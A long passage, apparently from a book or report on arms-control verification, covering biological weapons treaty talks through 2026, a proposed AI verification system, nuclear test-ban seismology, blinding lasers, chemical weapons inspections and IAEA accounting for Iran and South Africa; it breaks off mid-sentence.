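Meanwhile, the treaty's members had started looking for checks that would apply to all of them. In 1991 they set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group examined 21 measures. Some could be carried out from a distance, such as monitoring scientific publications, studying satellite images and requiring states to declare their laboratories. Others needed access to a site, such as interviewing staff, taking samples and auditing records.

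The experts reported in 1993 that no single measure would be enough but some combinations could be useful. For example, inspectors can check a declaration by visiting the site and comparing the building, staff and records with what was declared.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four measures has a 0.1 chance of exposing a forbidden programme. If they work independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. With the earlier values of G = 10 and L = 40, a cheat is deterred once the chance of timely detection exceeds 0.25, so the four measures would be enough, though one alone would not. But they are unlikely to be independent. A convincing vaccine plant with matching paperwork might defeat all four, leaving the combined chance of detection not much above 0.1.

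At the BWC Special Conference (1994), members generally thought the VEREX report provided "a good basis" for further work. They also noted that it had left technical questions open, including the identity of agents, types and quantities. Article I leaves much the same things undefined. Some members wanted any follow-up to consider the effect on research and industry.

Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had produced a compromise text. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain other facilities, such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. International staff would have visited some of the declared sites, mostly chosen at random, and a member could have asked for an investigation of a suspected breach. The host state would have kept considerable control over what visitors saw.

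In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that redrafting would not fix it. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted the weapons. He also said it would endanger secrets about biodefence and commercial products, and could weaken export controls.

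Supporters of the protocol had a good reply to the first argument. They wanted to make cheating harder and riskier, and to give members a lawful way to follow up a suspicion; they had never expected visits to catch every violator. A cheating country that had to declare its plants would need a cover story that held up against its records, staff and investigators, year after year. The draft also let hosts restrict access to protect secrets, partly because the Americans and others had insisted on it. Some supporters thought the United States was rejecting the text for weaknesses that American negotiators had put there.

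The two American arguments are in tension, though both can be right. The protocol might have needed more intrusive visits to work, and the United States would have liked those even less. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, and six years of talks did not solve it.

According to CBW Events (2022), a service that reports on the treaty's meetings, several non-aligned states (those in neither Cold War bloc) also criticized the compromise text, rejecting the way the chairman had put it together. In the service's view, some of the compromises would no longer make sense. But most governments wanted to keep negotiating, and the American rejection stopped them.

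### When the honest party looks guilty

In September 2001, less than two months after the rejection, journalists revealed three secret American biodefence projects. The CIA had built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested them filled with harmless material. The Pentagon had bought commercial equipment and built a small production plant to find out whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

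The government said all of this was defensive and therefore lawful. The bomblet was the hardest to justify, because the exception for protective purposes is in the clause on germs and toxins, not the clause on weapons. Critics argued that a bomblet is a banned weapon whatever its builder wants to learn from it. The government could reply that the weapons clause bans only equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", and that nobody had designed these copies for use against an enemy.

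If inspectors had found the same three projects in Russia, a Western government would probably have treated the secret bomblet, the secret plant and the new strain of anthrax as proof of an offensive programme. The United States had not listed the work in the voluntary reports that members exchange each year, so outsiders had no earlier declaration to compare with the government's explanation. The protocol would have required the United States to declare its biodefence programme, but might not have exposed these particular projects.

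Russia exploited the same gap in 2022, when it baselessly accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Russia called a formal meeting of the treaty's members and then made the first complaint to the Security Council in the treaty's history. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The three Western permanent members voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The vote blocked the complaint but did not establish that the accusation was false, and the treaty has no inspectors who could have regularly visited the laboratories and reported on their work.

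### The talks of 2026

In 2022, the members agreed to put verification back on their agenda and set up a working group to find ways to strengthen the treaty. The group was due to finish in December 2025, but it closed without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that the annual meeting of members opened and closed the following Monday, after Russia raised procedural objections that no other delegation explicitly supported.

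The group tried again in Geneva in August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the session day by day. On the first morning, delegations began to reject wording they had accepted in private, and the chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, told everyone to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious. Small groups made better progress during the rest of the week. By the end, delegations had agreed at least informally on 93.5 per cent of the text.

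That figure flatters the talks. Each agreed paragraph depends on agreement to the whole report, and the group works by consensus, so any one member can block it. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. In August, the United States questioned language on whether new verification arrangements might be "legally-binding", and India wanted any such arrangements to apply equally to all members. Delegations also disagreed about sanctions and export controls, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes as deeply contested. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.)

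Even if every member accepted the text, its only step on verification would be to create another group, open to all members, to discuss what measures might work. It would not authorize any inspections. The Dutch facilitator settled most of a dispute about the group's agenda by drawing on Article I. According to a United Nations transcript, the proposed topics were, in order, prohibited activities, agents and toxins, "including quantities", and equipment and means of delivery. More than thirty years after VEREX, the members are still negotiating how to begin discussing the same questions.

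The working group will hold its last session on 7–11 December 2026, according to the United Nations disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The group must then report to the treaty's review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Richard Guthrie, who writes CBW Events, heard individual delegates murmuring about using a different forum, and he thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be an obvious choice. States could use it to investigate alleged attacks, but it bans only the use of germ weapons, so outsiders still could not check what states were building.

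### Could AI do the checking?

President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised specialists, because the United States had resisted verification proposals since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel, who thinks the political attention could matter more than the technical proposal.

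The proposal contained little technical detail to assess. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a critique on the disarmament blog The Trench, notes that the passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the government published no plan. The government did not explain the proposal until December, at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The United States' flyer for the event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a question for discussion. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He did not discuss verification until his last paragraph, which called for new thinking but did not mention AI.

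Georgetown Security Studies Review describes a more concrete system. Software would read the annual reports in every language and compare them with budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers. It might flag a laboratory that had suddenly stopped publishing, or an institute that was buying equipment its declared work did not need. Human analysts would review these leads, and a government could then ask the other side for an explanation. The Review proposes a one-year voluntary trial.

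The system would depend on the information states disclose. In one recent year, 113 members submitted reports, but 74 of them restricted access to theirs. Only 39 of the treaty's 189 members, about a fifth, made their reports public. Software that relied on public information would have the most data on open countries, and might therefore raise the most suspicions about them. Reports can also leave out weapons work, as Biopreparat's would have done by describing only its work on vaccines.

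False alarms are another difficulty, because forbidden laboratories are presumably rare. Suppose the world has 10,000 laboratories, 10 of which do forbidden work, and the software flags 90 per cent of those and only 1 per cent of the rest. Even this extraordinarily good system would flag 9 guilty laboratories and about 100 innocent ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. Someone would have to visit the flagged laboratories to tell them apart, and the treaty gives nobody the right to do so.

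AI may help outsiders decide where to look, which was a weakness in the Soviet case, but they would still need access. Governments would also be reluctant to accept a suspicion raised by a rival's software. NTI (2025) welcomed the American initiative and pointed to its own earlier work on using machine learning against nuclear proliferation. NTI also has its own proposal, the INTENT framework. Any such proposal has to persuade states, including those with the most to hide, to reveal more than they do now.

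### Technology, politics or missing inspectors?

The visits of 1991 are good evidence that the technology itself is a problem. A defector had told the visitors where to look, and they got inside, but they still couldn't prove their case to their hosts. Inspection worked better in Iraq. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. They kept asking where it had gone, and in July 1995, a month before Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted that it had produced germ agents. The test of quantities in Article I can therefore work when a state cannot account for what it has. But Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and the inspectors had powers there that no major country would grant them on its own territory.

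Politics explains why the members never found out how well a permanent verification system could work. The Soviet Union would not have admitted inspectors in 1972, Russia kept them out of its army laboratories in the 1990s, and the United States ended the protocol talks in 2001. The technology influenced these decisions, since it is hard to inspect a biology laboratory without exposing its secrets. Still, governments could have accepted a weak system and tried to improve it, but they chose to have none.

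Inspectors alone would probably not have stopped Biopreparat. The Soviet government was willing to build a whole civilian industry as cover, and could have moved the most incriminating work to military sites. But regular visits would have made the programme harder to run on such a scale, and might have given someone like Pasechnik a safe person to talk to long before 1989. Although the purpose test limits how sure inspectors could ever be, the absence of inspectors left outsiders much less sure than they needed to be.

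CBW Events defends the convention on different grounds. Many people feared over the past half-century that germ weapons would become widespread. They have not, and CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit. No state today says that it has such weapons or that using them would be legitimate. Even a treaty that nobody can check may influence the scientists who would do the work. A government that starts a programme also has to hide it from its own citizens as well as from other countries.

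It is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed to this. Nixon gave up the weapons before the treaty existed, partly because he thought they were of little use, and other governments may have reached the same conclusion. We also know only about the programmes that somebody has exposed. The norm led the Soviet government, one of the treaty's three official custodians, to hide Biopreparat but not to stop it.

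## Bans that held on narrow, visible things

To check the biological weapons ban, an inspector has to judge what a laboratory's work is for. Three other agreements cover things that are easier to identify: a nuclear explosion in the open air, a laser designed to blind people, and a stock of poison gas. Governments have mostly kept all three agreements, although Syria broke the ban on gas and Russia very probably did too. The agreements differ in what the parties promised not to do, what outsiders could see, and what the parties gave up, and these differences help explain how well each has held.

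### The test ban of 1963

In July 1963, after ten days of talks in Moscow, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and to give up any other test that spread radioactive debris beyond the tester's borders. They could still test underground and build as many bombs as they liked.

Outsiders could detect most of what the treaty banned. An explosion in the air sends out sound and radio waves, and the wind carries its debris abroad. Sound from an underwater explosion can cross an ocean. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that Western and Soviet experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect both kinds of explosion when they met in Geneva in 1958. Explosions in space were harder to detect, and the United States launched its first satellites to watch for them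 only days after the treaty took effect. The treaty's five short articles do not mention inspectors, because each side expected to rely on its own instruments.

The parties gave up open-air nuclear tests at a time when they were testing heavily. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. The physicist Edward Teller warned senators that ratifying the treaty would give away the country's future safety. But American strategy was already moving away from very large warheads, which made open-air tests less useful, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff backed the treaty only on condition that an extensive underground programme continued. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

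None of the three original parties has openly tested above ground since. Both superpowers sometimes let debris from underground tests drift across a border, which the treaty forbids, but neither left the treaty over it. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans that looked like a small nuclear test. A White House panel thought it probably was not one, but many intelligence analysts disagreed, and no government has admitted responsibility. Even an above-ground test can be hard to attribute if it is small and far from land.

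### Three inspections or seven

If an underground explosion is deep enough to contain its debris, the only signal that travels far is ground shaking, which earthquakes also cause. In 1958 the experts accepted only one way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. In practice, the first movement was often too faint to distinguish from background noise.

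The experts also had data from only one contained underground nuclear test. They proposed a network of 160 to 170 control posts, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of tremors as large as a five-kiloton explosion (equal to 5,000 tonnes of TNT). That would leave 20 to 100 suspicious tremors a year for inspectors to investigate. After further American tests that October, Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the number would probably be 700 to 3,000, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number for those two countries was about zero.

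Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated what the network could detect. He had also misjudged how large an explosion a given tremor implied. According to Richards and Zavales, he was apparently using the relation

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. In 1960 the United States proposed to ban only underground tests of magnitude 4.75 or above. By this relation, that corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Later data from the Nevada test site gave m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, which brings the figure down to about 10. At the main Soviet site, where the ground transmitted the waves better, the relation was m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, and the figure is 2.5. American officials thought their proposal would leave the Soviets free to test a bomb larger than the one dropped on Hiroshima. It would in fact have held them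 to about a sixth of that size.

Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a cheat could muffle a test by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. He estimated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, while a government panel expected a cavity to make the bomb look about ten times smaller. Soviet scientists conceded the theory but doubted that anyone could do it in practice. Their doubt was reasonable, because the United States expected to spend a year and $3.2 million preparing a cavity for a 100-ton test of the idea, and by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting on the cavity.

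Because of these doubts, the Americans insisted on sending inspectors to suspicious sites. "We would not buy any plan without on-site inspection, to be foolproof," one of them recalled in an oral history from ADST (2016), which records diplomats' memories. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Washington considered a promise to disarm empty without controls, while Moscow considered controls without disarmament to be espionage. The table, which draws on Richards and Zavales and a chronology in Time magazine, shows how many visits a year each side would accept on Soviet territory.

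| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |

The two sides had not even agreed on what an inspection would involve. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963) contains the American proposal. For each visit, the United States and Britain would pick a Soviet tremor and send about 14 of their own experts, plus others from neutral countries. The team could fly low over an area of up to 500 square kilometres, search it on foot and drill. The Soviets could keep the team out of a sensitive military site, but if they abused this right, the other side could leave the treaty. Romania's delegate replied that the demand rested on bad data, because the Americans had for years based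 their estimates of Soviet earthquakes on records from 1932 to 1936.

By then, new research had led the Americans to expect only 10 to 15 unexplained Soviet tremors of magnitude 4.75 or more each year. Suppose there are 12, one of which is a secret test, and that inspectors choose among them at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Three visits have a 25 per cent chance of exposing it, and seven have a 58 per cent chance. If the Soviets needed three secret tests, all among the 12, the chance of exposing at least one would rise to 62 per cent with three visits and 95 per cent with seven.

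Whether 25 per cent is enough depends on what the cheat would gain and lose. With the invented values used earlier, G = 10 and L = 40, the chance must exceed 25 per cent, so three visits fall just short for a single test. If L is 100, a chance of just over 10 per cent is enough, and three visits are more than sufficient. The real values depend on how much a secret test would help the Soviet Union and how harshly other countries would respond, which seismographs cannot measure.

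In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, suggested a way to settle the dispute over the number of inspections. About three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets, so the United States could accept three inspections a year anywhere in the Soviet Union if it got two more that it could use only in the Kurils. He thought this would deter cheating about as well as five ordinary inspections, but he was not sure that the Soviets wanted a ban. Even with an agreed number of inspections, a ban on all tests probably could not have won enough votes in the U.S. Senate. In July both governments settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests.

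### Who decides what is adequate

*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) examines these talks and the later attempts to revive them. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher found that governments agree on verification when the most important players, at home and abroad, want the treaty and think they can accept the burdens of checking it. Opponents of a treaty can use real technical problems to block it. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), she argues that technical evidence limits the range of reasonable answers, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. Daley describes the figures three and seven as political judgments of this kind.

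Later events support her. In the 1960s seismologists found that they could tell earthquakes from explosions by comparing waves that travel through the Earth's interior with waves that spread along its surface. For the same strength of interior wave, an earthquake produces surface waves about six times larger than an explosion does. By the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, monitors could do what the United States had wanted in 1963, without the network of control posts. If seismology had been the main obstacle, a full ban should have followed soon, but governments did not agree on one until 1996. Gallagher's history ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a full ban was not a priority even if it could be verified satisfactorily.

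American officials tried to define an adequate standard for verification. According to The New Atlantis (2010), the negotiator Paul Nitze said in the 1980s that verification is effective if it detects any "militarily significant" violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later added that it should detect patterns of small violations. The standard rightly emphasises timing, but it includes no test for which violations are significant, so the same argument can start again over each treaty.

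### What monitors can detect today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. It is not yet in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. But 307 of the 337 facilities planned for its monitoring system have been certified, according to KNDC, Kazakhstan's national data centre. The CTBTO runs the system, and Floyd (2026) says in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that it can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. That is roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit the Americans thought they were proposing in 1960 was nearly forty times larger. The system detected all six tests that North Korea has declared.

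Governments can still disagree about whether a nuclear test with a yield below 500 tonnes happened. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret underground test at Lop Nur, its old test site, on 22 June 2020. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that an American official, Christopher Yeaw, cited a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded at a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres away. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He also said China had muffled the explosion in a cavity. China called the allegation entirely unfounded.

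The monitoring organisation supported neither side. Floyd (2026) said the system had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the size it can reliably identify. Their published coordinates are nearly 60 kilometres apart, which fits poorly with a single explosion, though such weak signals are hard to locate precisely. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists the possibilities: a test too small for the system, a test the analysts missed, or no test.

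The magnitude constrains the yield only loosely. At 2.75, the older formula for the Soviet site gives about 5 tonnes, and the one for Nevada gives about 36. If a cavity had made the bomb look ten times smaller, the true yields would be about 50 and 360 tonnes. Seismologists derived both formulas from much larger explosions in other places, so all four figures are rough.

The United States has similar suspicions about Russia. *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025), an advocacy paper, quotes a 2020 report in which the State Department said Russia had carried out experiments that "created nuclear yield". The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States takes it to forbid any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but seismic stations cannot detect very small ones. Once the treaty is in force, members will be able to request on-site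 inspections. For now, governments can only try to improve their instruments. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to help it detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times (2026).

### Lasers designed to blind

In October 1995, members of a treaty on conventional weapons adopted a protocol against blinding lasers, which more than 100 states have since joined. It covers laser weapons specifically designed, as at least one of their combat functions, "to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses. Members may not use these weapons or transfer them to anyone. Blindness counts as permanent only if it is incurable and seriously disabling, with sight worse than 20/200 in both eyes together. (Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from a sign that most people can read at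 200.)

The exceptions are broad. The protocol does not forbid a laser that blinds someone incidentally while measuring a distance, guiding a bomb or disabling a camera. It also permits dazzlers, which briefly overwhelm a person's sight. A soldier looking through binoculars has enhanced vision, so a weapon designed only to injure people using magnifying optics is arguably lawful.

The protocol also does not forbid making or owning a blinding laser; its members agreed only not to use or sell one. But an army has little reason to pay for a weapon it cannot lawfully fire. The US Army had been about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could disable enemy optics and destroy eyesight at long range. Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross campaigned against such weapons, and in autumn 1995 the Defense Department renounced lasers designed to blind and the Army cancelled the programme. A Chinese state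 company had advertised a portable laser, the ZM-87, as able to injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. China joined the protocol in 1998 and reportedly stopped producing the laser about two years later.

Nobody inspects laser factories or armouries. Outsiders rely on advertisements, military budgets and reports of injuries, and the cause of an injury may be unclear. In 1997, before the protocol took effect, a Canadian pilot and an American naval officer suffered eye injuries while photographing a Russian merchant ship from a helicopter. American officials thought the injuries were consistent with a laser, but a search of the ship found none.

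More recent accusations have mostly concerned temporary effects. The United States said in 2018 that Chinese lasers had caused minor eye injuries to aircrew in Djibouti, and the Philippines said in 2023 that a Chinese coast guard ship had briefly blinded some of its sailors. China denied the first accusation and said its crew in the second incident had used harmless devices. Even if both accusations are true, neither incident clearly breached the protocol, which covers only permanent blindness. No member is publicly confirmed to have used a banned laser in war.

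### Poison gas, counted and uncounted

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it defines weapons by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts as one if somebody intends it for a forbidden use. But the negotiators also listed specific chemicals, whose quantities inspectors can check.

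Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. A state may keep at most one tonne of these in total, for medicine, research or protection. Schedule 2 includes weapon ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. A state must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, and inspectors can visit if the plant makes more than 200 tonnes. The inspectors compare the equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

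A member can also ask for an inspection of any site in another member's territory. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), these challenge inspections can start within 12 hours of notice, and the accused state cannot refuse them. No member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years. The accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused state could claim to have been cleared.

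The convention has worked best on weapons that states admitted to having. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitored their destruction. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, finished in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. Outsiders have very good evidence that these weapons are gone because inspectors measured them first, but the inspectors could not measure anything a government left off its list.

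Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But inspectors later found traces of undeclared agents, and the government repeatedly revised its declaration without explaining the traces. OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine on several occasions. Chlorine is not on any of the lists because water companies and factories need so much of it, but the purpose test still forbids using it as a weapon. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. The inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, and then estimated that they might have more than 100 sites to check.

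Russia's case is harder to prove. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret, and blamed the Russian state. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not determine who had made it. Novichoks were not on the lists until members added some of them in 2019. In 2020, OPCW laboratories found a related but still unlisted agent in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies responsibility for both poisonings.

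An assassin needs only a tiny fraction of the nerve agent an army would need. A small laboratory could make enough Novichok for a murder without coming near the quantities that inspectors look for in industry, so routine inspections were never likely to find it. Russia's army may have broken the convention too. In 2024 the United States accused it of using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine, and the OPCW found tear gas, which the convention forbids as a method of warfare, in samples that Ukraine had collected from the front.

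### Did anyone want what they gave up?

One objection is that these refusals held because there was little demand for the weapons. This explanation fits blinding lasers best. Armies kept the lasers they valued most, and a rifle stops an enemy more reliably than a blinding laser. The protocol has no inspections, so verification explains almost none of its success. Low military value and public revulsion explain most of it, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Many soldiers dreaded coming home blind more than other wounds, which was a reason both to be horrified by the weapon and to keep it out of enemy hands.

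The objection also explains much of the record on gas. By the 1990s, trained troops had masks and protective suits, the major powers had better weapons, and the United States had already decided to destroy most of its ageing stock. The ban failed where chemical weapons were still useful, which was against Syrian towns where people had little protection and in assassinations with nerve agents. Revulsion did not prevent the attacks in Syria, but it helped bring about the threat of force that made Syria join the convention. Verification helped rivals destroy their stocks without relying on one another's word, but inspectors found it much harder to stop a government that had lied in its declaration.

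The test ban is the best answer to the objection. Both superpowers badly wanted to test nuclear weapons, and they had been testing at a record rate in the year before they stopped testing in the open. Each could see whether the other had stopped. But the visible tests also put radioactive fallout into milk, so public fear pushed governments to ban the same tests that their instruments could detect. That makes it hard to say how much of the ban's success is due to verification.

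An earlier pause helps to separate these causes. From late 1958 the three powers stopped all their tests, including underground ones, without a treaty. Open-air tests were as easy to detect then as in 1963, and people already feared fallout. Yet the Soviet Union openly resumed testing in September 1961. The comparison is imperfect, because the pause was less formal than a treaty and the superpowers were in the middle of a crisis over Berlin. Still, it suggests that being able to detect a breach was not enough to prevent one. After 1963 both superpowers could keep developing weapons through underground tests, which made the promise much easier to keep.

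Political conditions also affect how much verification a treaty gets. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification in 31 arms agreements from 0 to 100. The scores depend on the weights they chose. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than treaties on low-risk ones, but there were many exceptions, which the politics of the negotiations explained better than the danger of the weapons did. The highest scores went to agreements such as the START I nuclear treaty, at about 59, where both superpowers had the means and the incentive to demand strict checks. If governments accept strict checks mainly when they already want a treaty to work, some of the success of well-verified treaties comes from that wish and not from the inspectors.

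France and China refused to sign the 1963 test ban. France was still developing its arsenal, and China had yet to test its first bomb. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and after that they tested underground.

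## Refusals backed by the loss of means

A country that has promised not to build a nuclear bomb is easier to believe if it has no plutonium or highly enriched uranium, because it cannot make a bomb without one of them. Outsiders worry less about its intentions, but they still need to know how long it would take to get the material and whether anyone would notice. Inspectors can estimate this fairly well for nuclear material because they can weigh it. It is much harder to measure skill, or how close someone is to making an organism that nobody has made yet.

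### How much material makes a bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its checks around a "significant quantity", which its 2022 glossary defines as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This amount includes material that would be lost in making the parts. Inspectors also need to know how fast a state could use diverted material, so the agency estimates how long it would take to turn each form of material into metal bomb parts. The last column of the table gives the agency's goals for detecting a sudden diversion, taken from the 2001 edition of the glossary.

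| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% U-235) | 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Either of these inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
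| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The agency may accept longer delays in states where it has found no sign of hidden nuclear work. Elsewhere it cautiously assumes that the state already has the plants it needs, has practised on substitute materials and has finished every other part of the bomb. Even so, the one-month goal is lenient for metal, because a state this well prepared could finish shaping its parts with about three weeks left.

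The agency plans its measurements to give either a "high" (90 per cent) or a "low" (20 per cent) chance of detection. With the invented values used earlier, G = 10 and L = 40, a chance above 25 per cent deters a cheat, so the low setting would not be enough by itself.

The quantities are open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the United States Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the agency's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the agency used that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, at member states' expense. The official quantity may therefore be too high partly because a lower one would be expensive.

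An outsider can calculate a country's breakout time from how much uranium it has, how enriched that uranium is, and how fast the country's plants can enrich it further. Inspectors can measure all three if they have access.

### Iran after the inspectors lost access

Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily. They calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, the stock contains about 265 kilograms of U-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kilograms each. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* describes an interview in which Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, gave a consistent estimate of up to ten bombs.

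Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the damaged sites. In a report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that his agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, inspectors cannot verify where the 440.9 kilograms are, or what has happened to another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect a diversion of material like the 60 per cent stock within a month, but by the time of Grossi's report, seventeen months had passed since the bombing began.

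The agency has also lost track of Iran's centrifuges. Iran told it in 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. They have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Member states had asked Grossi to report the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment of the uranium, along with Iran's stock of centrifuges, according to what the Iranian news site Tabnak says is the full text of his report (*متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, 2026). He could not supply this information, which an outsider would need to work out a breakout time.

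The old estimate has therefore widened into a range almost too broad to use. If the uranium is still under rubble and Iran has no working centrifuges, a bomb could be years away. If Iran has moved some of the uranium to a small hidden plant, it might need only weeks to enrich enough for a bomb. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stock had not moved, which is much weaker evidence than a measurement. Tabnak correctly notes that the report does not prove any diversion. The bombing very probably made Iran less able to build a bomb, but it also ended the inspections that could have shown by how much.

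Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it, and accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for air strikes. Iraq had a similar reason to fear inspectors in the 1990s. Iran's fear may be genuine even if it is also hiding something.

### How South Africa showed that its bombs were gone

South Africa gave up its nuclear bombs by choice and then tried to convince others that it had done so. It secretly built six during the 1970s and 1980s, and had partly built a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme. All used a simple "gun" design, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Workers took the bombs apart, melted down the uranium and returned it to the state nuclear corporation. They also destroyed most of the programme's records.

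South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave inspectors a list of its nuclear plants and material that September, without mentioning any weapons. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the country's nuclear corporation, later explained that the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. But the inspectors soon became suspicious because the corporation was storing a large amount of weapons-grade uranium metal.

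They had to establish that the list was complete, which is much harder than checking that the items on it exist. In von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), in *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, three agency officials describe the work. For several months the inspectors compared the material with operating and accounting records from the time, and they needed South Africa's help to get into closed plants and old archives. They could then do a material balance, which for an enrichment plant means checking that

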